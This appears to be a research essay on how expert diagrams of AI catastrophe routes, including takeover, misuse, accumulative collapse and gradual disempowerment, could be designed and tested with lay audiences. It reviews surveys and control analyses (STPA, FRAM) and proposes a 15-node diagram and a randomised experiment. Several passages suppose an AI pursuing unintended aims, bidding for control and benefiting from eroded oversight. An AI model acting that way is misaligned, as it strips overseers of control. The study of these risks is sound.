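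So lay people think of catastrophe without a diagram, at least when a survey raises the idea. But a high rating for "AI destroys humanity" doesn't show whether someone imagines a sudden takeover or a long decline. Petrova also reports that the public rated nearly everything at about the same level of concern, whereas the experts distinguished more between scenarios. The data are from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT set off a wave of news coverage.

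The experts were mostly researchers from Germany and the Netherlands, and other specialists might have answered differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. If a team recruited only general AI researchers to draw its expert model, the model might include few catastrophic routes of any kind. Recruiting only safety researchers could add a great deal of detail about the routes they happened to study.

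Trippenbach and colleagues found a different emphasis. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that wants to mobilise the public on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. It found that 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. That October, the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

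Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk did worst overall. Inequality and mental health also did badly, and messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. The results support the idea that jobs come to mind easily, but give less support to the idea that concentrated power does. Each theme had only three messages, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental-health score.

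These findings conflict with the German ones less than they seem to. A person can think extinction likely and still not sign a petition about it. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. The message test measured motivation and forced people to choose between themes, so it can't show whether worrying about one risk makes people worry less about another.

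People who are new to the subject may also change their minds quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave a 13-minute talk and then discussed objections with Kestin. The median estimate of the risk rose from about 50 to 70 per cent. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised theirs.

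The audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The question also combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so an increase could reflect either a takeover or a gradual loss of influence. Still, the newcomers' answers suggest that the first detailed account people encounter could affect their views a good deal. A talk on gradual disempowerment might have changed their answers just as much, but there was no such talk to compare.

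### How a wider diagram could tilt the other way

If people already talk readily about jobs, their answers will have many chances to match a wider diagram. Suppose 12 of 20 interviewees mention lost jobs and three describe an AI seizing control. A coder who counted nodes would find four times as many people on the gradual route as on the takeover route. But perhaps only two of the 12 go on to say that people who aren't needed for work could lose their influence over employers or governments, while the other ten talk only about unemployment. If the coder counted only the people who made that connection, two would be on the gradual disempowerment route and three on the takeover route.

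The message tests suggest that this could happen in practice. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. So not every remark about losing work shows that someone understands gradual disempowerment, though these people may still have realized that lost work could mean lost power.

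Dismissing concern about jobs as a distraction from the serious risks would be just as wrong. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave inequality and unemployment a more than 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even with practical precautions, making this one of only five risks on their list to stay above that level. Unemployment can therefore have its own node in the diagram, with an arrow to lost influence. Interviewees get credit for that arrow only if they mention the link.

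If people tend to start by assuming that every route is equally likely, a diagram that gives each route the same space could also make an unlikely route seem about as probable as a likely one. Even talking about a remote danger can make it seem more real. Slovic and colleagues give the example of scientists who publicised hypothetical risks from recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and soon regretted it. The public debate grew more frightening, and people often forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

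This objection would be stronger if experts had agreed on which AI routes are unlikely. They rated competitive dynamics among the most severe risks, and they weren't asked about gradual disempowerment as such. The probability of takeover isn't settled either. Takeover also isn't always the better-specified route, since Chin had to borrow some of its physical steps from a fictional scenario. Giving the routes equal space may overstate one of them, but existing estimates don't show which.

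Even a well-balanced diagram could lead to an unfair comparison if the survey asked about the routes in different ways. Takeover is naturally a yes-or-no event, while human influence is a quantity that can shrink. A survey might therefore ask for the chance of a takeover but the amount of influence people might lose. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants estimated how many people die out of every 100,000 who get influenza, and the average answer was 393. Other participants learned how many people had caught influenza and estimated how many of them had died, and their answers worked out to 6 per 100,000. If the question format can change estimates for the same illness by a factor of 65, a survey that used different formats for the two routes couldn't show which worried respondents more.

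## Which designs could show all the routes together, and how could they be tested?

Researchers could draw one expert model of takeover, misuse, collapse and gradual disempowerment in at least five ways. They could put every route in one loop-free diagram with the shared causes at the top, draw an overview with a separate page for each route, or make separate diagrams of equal size. They could also use a single causal loop diagram or chart who is supposed to control what.

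A mental-models study needs a design that keeps the feedback, lets coders match interview remarks to the diagram, makes sense to lay readers and gives the routes comparable prominence. None of the five designs does all of this well.

### One diagram with shared causes

The simplest design shows "competition" and "work handed to AI" once each, with arrows to every route they affect. Coders could use it much as they use the radon diagram. If an interviewee says that companies cut corners to keep up with each other, the coder matches the remark to one node, and the arrows link that node to misuse and takeover as well as gradual loss. The diagram leaves out the feedback unless its author repeats some nodes or adds arrows with a time delay.

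The experts also have to agree on the nodes. *Expert and Lay Mental Models of Ecosystems* (Lazo, Kinnell and colleagues, 1999) reports that for radon, one physicist drew the diagram and other experts agreed with it. Agreement was harder to reach on ecosystems, a word that five professors in a focus group applied to anything from a worm's surroundings to the range of a migratory duck. The researchers wrote the group's terms on cards and asked six other interviewees, all university ecologists, to arrange them, add or remove some, and draw the links. The researchers then merged the six maps by keeping every concept that appeared in at least half of them.

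The merged map shows the parts of an ecosystem, such as air, water, soil and species. It leaves out processes such as nutrient cycling, which take many forms and would each need a different arrangement of the parts. Lazo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the map static. The same method applied to AI could produce an agreed list of firms, governments, models and workers that didn't show how anyone loses influence.

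The merging rule could also delete a route. Suppose all six experts on an AI panel described a takeover and two of them also described gradual disempowerment. Under the 50 per cent rule, gradual disempowerment would disappear, although a third of the panel had raised it. For a disputed hazard, it would be better to keep every node and label each with the number of experts who named it.

Lazo and colleagues then interviewed 32 residents of central Pennsylvania. Twenty-three talked about things being connected, but only six mentioned processes, and people generally couldn't explain how the connections worked. Unlike the radon interviews, these revealed no specific false beliefs. The expert map may be part of the reason, because researchers can't check ideas about a process against a map of parts. The researchers concluded that a threat to one part, such as an endangered species, may be fairly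 easy to communicate, while risks that involve complex processes probably take more work. Similarly, a lost job is easy to communicate, but the loss of bargaining power that follows is a process, so it is probably harder to explain.

### An overview with a page for each route

*Expert Modeling of Environmental Impacts* (Whitaker and Focht, 2001) describes an expert model of the Illinois River basin in eastern Oklahoma, which has farms, septic tanks, gravel mines, tourists and several agencies that regulate them. The model has 761 influences, far too many for one sheet of paper, so the top page shows five subsystems and further pages add detail. One symbol marks nodes that have more influences leading to them on another page. Another marks nodes that appear on several pages, such as flooding.

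| Subsystem | Influences | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 58 | Deterioration of the stream channel |
| Biological | 168 | Threat to public health or the environment |
| Economic | 179 | Unstable or stagnant economy |
| Social | 159 | Dissatisfaction with quality of life |
| Political | 197 | Policy that affects the other four |

Because each subsystem had its own end point, nobody had to convert riverbank erosion into lost wages. A model of AI risks could likewise have one end point for deaths and another for lost influence.

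The political subsystem has more than three times as many influences as the physical one. Researchers who gave each AI route its own page would have to watch for a similar imbalance, because experts on takeover might fill more pages. The links between pages, which in an AI model would show how weaker oversight makes an attack easier, also need their own reviewers. Whitaker and Focht name 13 outside experts who checked the model, and only two checked more than one subsystem.

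The top page keeps one important feedback loop. When harm in a subsystem becomes bad enough, people make demands on politicians, who may respond with a policy that reduces the harm. A researcher who copied this page for AI would assume that public pressure keeps working, which gradual disempowerment puts in doubt.

Whitaker and Focht report that the project used the model to interview stakeholders about the basin, so a diagram this large can at least guide interviews. They don't report how well people understood the diagram. The project was preparing a slightly simplified computer version with pictures and maps for policymakers and stakeholders.

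### Separate diagrams of equal size

Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) noted that most risk-ranking exercises described their risks in widely varying ways, which made the risks hard to compare. In their method, experts define the risks, choose the attributes that matter and describe every risk on a standard summary sheet. Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2004), in *Ecological Risk Ranking*, extended the sheets to environmental harm. They used 20 attributes and had 23 lay people rank ten hazards in a fictional county.

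In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001), 218 risk managers ranked the dangers at a fictional school in two ways, by overall judgement and by a procedure based on separate attributes. The two rankings agreed reasonably well, which suggests that the managers had stable views about the sheets they were given. However, slanted sheets could also produce stable views.

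An AI version would give every route the same number of nodes and the same level of detail. Lay readers would probably find this design the easiest because each diagram is small. Coders would have trouble with remarks that connect two routes, such as "nobody's left who would spot a hacker", because neither diagram would show the connection. A fixed template can also require an "event" in a route that has none, as happened in Chin's flowcharts.

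### One causal loop diagram

A causal loop diagram preserves feedback better than the other designs, and coders could match a remark such as "it just keeps going" to a loop. The main difficulty is size. Proust and Newell (2020), in *Constructing Influence Diagrams & Causal Loop Diagrams*, advise using no more than ten variables, which leaves two or three for each of the four routes. They also point out that every variable in a loop is both a cause and an effect, so the diagram won't show a reader where the trouble starts.

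This design could bias comparisons against takeover. Proust and Newell recommend naming each variable as a quantity that can rise or fall, such as "level of trust in community". Competition and human influence fit that rule, but a takeover or an attack is a single event. The person drawing the diagram would have to write something like "risk of takeover" and put it at the edge, while the gradual processes filled the middle.

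### A diagram of who is in control

Chin recommended systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for non-linear risks. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can occur even when every part works. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025; not the Barrett who worked on ASI-PATH) applies the method to AI. Its basic diagram has a controller, an actuator that carries out the controller's commands, a process that the controller tries to keep within safe limits, and a sensor that reports back. The controller acts on a "process model", a set of beliefs about how the process behaves, similar to a mental model.

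The analysis has four steps. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws the control structure. Next, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe: it might be missing, unnecessary, badly timed or in force for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out why each of these problems could occur.

A tax office might use an AI to assess returns, with a manager who can pause it and staff who check a sample of its work. The unsafe action is failing to pause the AI. This may happen because the sample is too small to reveal the errors, because the manager's beliefs about the AI date from an older version, or because the manager knows about the errors but has nobody left to do the AI's work. Barrett and colleagues include this kind of dependence on AI among their scenarios, along with safety rules that officials relax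 after a few lucky years without an accident. They also describe controls that decay unnoticed until some event exposes several weaknesses at once. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, they warn investigators not to concentrate on that event.

Control diagrams can show gradual erosion inside an organisation. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, chose STPA over fault trees partly because fault trees assume an identifiable trigger, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They combined it with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines whether ordinary variation in people's work can weaken control even when everything works as designed. At an AI company, for example, the same pressures weaken all the safeguards together: exceptions to the access rules accumulate, staff delete alarms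 that have never caught anything, and the amount of AI-written code grows while the reviewers' time does not.

FRAM suits gradual loss, but it assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, so it fits misuse and takeover badly. Carlucci and colleagues also accept that different analysts would plausibly draw different structures from the same sources. That is tolerable in a safety review but more of a problem in a diagram that researchers use to judge whether lay people are right.

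It is also unclear who the controller would be for a whole society. Barrett and colleagues leave systems without a single controller to later work. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. People can lose control in this sense without any AI gaining it. Humanity has sometimes had a working loop. For example, scientists detected the thinning of the ozone layer, and governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and then did so. But Chin and colleagues describe humanity as having "no defined locus of authority", and they see gradual loss of control as the combined effect of many local, often sensible decisions to delegate. They leave how competing actors interact to further work, so the framework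 doesn't yet explain how two firms weaken each other's oversight.

Asking who senses, decides and acts is still useful, because a node that counts reviewers can show strong oversight even when that oversight has no effect. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea advertised a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had reportedly written. Chin and colleagues cite reports that seven people took part in a four-stage approval, that some signed off without opening the attachments, and that the slogan was added later without approval.

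Such a diagram has some precedent in mental-models studies. *Flash flood risks and warning decisions* combines the views of forecasters, public officials and broadcasters interviewed around Boulder, Colorado, in one model of the decisions in the warning system. *A mental models study of hurricane forecast and warning production* describes a similar model based partly on interviews with forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center. These professionals shared the task of warning people in time, whereas the public, AI companies and governments have no such common task, and many people have no formal role in controlling AI.

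### How the designs compare

| Design | Keeps feedback? | Can coders use it? | Can lay readers follow it? | Comparable prominence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loop-free diagram | Only with delayed arrows or repeated nodes | Yes | Probably, if it stays small | Yes, if each route has similar detail |
| Overview with detail pages | Yes, if the overview allows loops or delays | Yes, at two levels of detail | The overview, probably | Yes in the overview, but the pages can drift apart |
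| Matched separate diagrams | Little, and none between routes | Yes, except for links between routes | Probably the easiest | Yes, even if the routes differ in likelihood |
| One causal loop diagram | Yes | Yes, including remarks about loops | Hard with more than about ten variables | Tends to favour gradual routes |
| Control diagram | Corrections yes, competition poorly | Yes for an organisation, less so for a society | Unknown | Favours loss of control over misuse |

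These judgements about lay readers are predictions, since nobody has tested the five designs against one another. For the expert model, a loop-free overview with shared causes and a few delayed arrows seems best, backed by detail pages of similar length. Late in the interview, interviewers could ask two questions taken from the control diagram, "Who would notice?" and "Who could stop it?"

### A candidate with 15 nodes

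The overview below has five shared causes, two nodes for each of four routes, and two outcomes. Competitive erosion of oversight is a shared cause and has no route of its own. Three nodes are events: the AI bid for control, the attack and the joint failure of many institutions. The other twelve are quantities, named so that each can rise or fall.

| Node | Arrows into it from the same period | Delayed arrows from the period before |
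|---|---|---|
| **Shared causes** | | |
| Competitive pressure | None | Work and decisions handed to AI |
| Strength of public rules on AI | Competitive pressure | People's influence; death and hardship |
| Work and decisions handed to AI | Competitive pressure; public rules | None |
| People's ability to work without AI | Work and decisions handed to AI | None |
| Human oversight of AI | Competitive pressure; public rules; ability to work without AI | None |
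| **Takeover** | | |
| AI pursuit of unintended aims | Competitive pressure | None |
| AI bid for control | Unintended aims; human oversight; work and decisions handed to AI | None |
| **Misuse** | | |
| Harmful users' access to powerful AI | Public rules | None |
| Large-scale attack using AI | Harmful users' access; human oversight | None |
| **Accumulative collapse** | | |
| Reliance on the same AI models | Work and decisions handed to AI | None |
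| Many institutions fail together | Reliance on the same models; ability to work without AI; large-scale attack | None |
| **Gradual disempowerment** | | |
| Institutions' need for people | Work and decisions handed to AI | None |
| People's bargaining power | Institutions' need for people | None |
| **Outcomes** | | |
| People's influence over the economy, culture and the state | Bargaining power; AI bid for control | None |
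| Death and hardship | AI bid for control; large-scale attack; many institutions fail together; people's influence | None |

The diagram has 26 ordinary arrows and three delayed ones. The ordinary arrows never form a loop. The delayed arrows carry the feedback:

- Each handover of work to AI adds to the pressure on rivals in the next period.
- As people lose influence, public rules weaken, which allows more work to pass to AI.
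- Death and hardship can lead the public to demand stronger rules, which counteracts the other two processes.

Gradual erosion raises the chance of a takeover in two ways. An AI that already runs payrolls and power stations has less control left to seize, so the diagram has an arrow from "work and decisions handed to AI" to "AI bid for control". People who can no longer do the work are worse at checking it, so lost skills weaken oversight, which makes a bid for control easier. Weaker oversight also makes an attack more likely, and lost influence can lead to weaker rules and easier access for harmful users in the next period.

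Suppose, for illustration, that a large attack has a 1 per cent chance in a year with strong oversight and a 4 per cent chance with weak oversight. If the chance that oversight is weak rises from 20 to 70 per cent, the yearly chance of an attack changes as follows:

- **Before:** 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6%
- **After:** 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 4% = 3.1%

The risk of misuse has almost doubled, although no attacker has become more skilled or determined. A diagram that showed only misuse would probably lead readers to look for the cause among the attackers.

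The candidate diagram has nodes for most of the invented council worker's answer about benefit claims, but none for "a few big companies running everything". It also can't show a group of people using AI to seize power for themselves. This is a serious omission, because the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated centralisation of power among the most severe risks. Adding centralisation of power would take the diagram beyond 15 nodes, and 15 is already likely to be more than most readers can manage at once.

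The candidate diagram also reduces culture to one outcome, and it doesn't show that skills and influence carry over from one period to the next, as a numerical model would have to. It has no decision node, so researchers would add one for the choice their message is meant to inform, such as whether to support a law, and draw an arrow from it to "strength of public rules on AI". The diagram doesn't show which route is most likely.

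### A randomised test

An experiment could show whether the choice of diagram changes what readers understand, remember and worry about. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* is a partial precedent. That survey randomly assigned AI experts to one of four readings, including, as a baseline, a magazine article about AI that avoided existential risk. The readings came from different writers, so they differed in style as well as argument. A test of diagrams should use the same node wording in every diagram.

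The researchers would randomly assign lay adults to four groups. Everyone would read the same short introduction to AI and spend the same amount of time on the materials:

| Group | Material after the introduction |
|---|---|
| No diagram | A text of similar length about AI that doesn't mention catastrophe |
| Takeover only | One diagram with six nodes |
| Combined | The 15-node candidate |
| Matched | Four diagrams with six nodes each, in random order |

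The six-node diagrams can all come from the candidate. Each would have three shared causes, two nodes specific to its route and one outcome. Competitive pressure and work handed to AI would be shared causes in the diagrams for both takeover and gradual disempowerment. The third would be human oversight for takeover and public rules for gradual disempowerment.

The first outcome is the set of routes people recall unprompted. Participants would answer an open question about how AI could cause a catastrophe before any other question mentioned a route, then answer it again a week later. Coders who didn't know which diagram each person had seen would sort the answers. Participants would then rate their concern about each route from 0 to 100, in the same format for every route. Relative concern is the rating for takeover minus the rating for gradual disempowerment.

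The comprehension test would come last, because its questions reveal the routes. People who saw only the takeover diagram shouldn't lose marks for not knowing about bargaining power, so the main score should cover only the takeover links that appear in all three sets of diagrams. Extra questions could test whether the combined group understood the delayed arrows.

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose that is 5 points on a 100-point scale, and that ratings have a standard deviation of 25. With the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the number needed in each group is:

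2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 5² = 2 × 7.84 × 25 = 392

So each group needs about 390 people, and four groups need almost 1,600. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people. With 390 per group, the study could also detect a rise from 20 to about 29 per cent in the share who recall a gradual route.

This calculation covers one planned comparison, which should be between relative concern in the takeover-only group and in the combined group. Comparing all six pairs of groups would take about 600 people per group, with a standard correction for the added risk of false positives. The sample size also depends on the correlation between the two ratings that make up relative concern. If each rating has a standard deviation of 25 and the correlation is 0.5, relative concern also has a standard deviation of 25. If the correlation is only 0.2, that rises to about 32, and the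 single planned comparison needs roughly 630 people per group. A small pilot study would help estimate the standard deviation before the researchers pay for the full sample.

If the takeover-only group worried more about takeover, relative to gradual disempowerment, than both the no-diagram and combined groups did, that would be good evidence that the takeover-only diagram skews people's concern toward takeover. If the combined group worried more about gradual disempowerment than the no-diagram group did, the result would be harder to interpret, because the combined diagram might have informed people about a neglected risk or exaggerated a remote one.

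The combined diagram is also more than twice the size of the takeover-only diagram, so people could understand it poorly because of its size. A fifth group could see a 15-node diagram about takeover alone, which would require another 390 people. If that group understood the takeover links as poorly as the combined group did, size would be the likely reason.

The experiment tests readers, but bias could also enter earlier, when coders compare interviews with the expert model. In a small test, researchers could give 20 transcripts of interviews about AI to two pairs of coders, one pair using a takeover-only diagram and the other using the candidate diagram. They would then compare how many remarks each pair set aside as off topic and how often the two coders in each pair agreed. If the coders using the candidate diagram included many more remarks but often disagreed about where to put them,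 its nodes would need clearer definitions before anyone used it to judge what the public knows.
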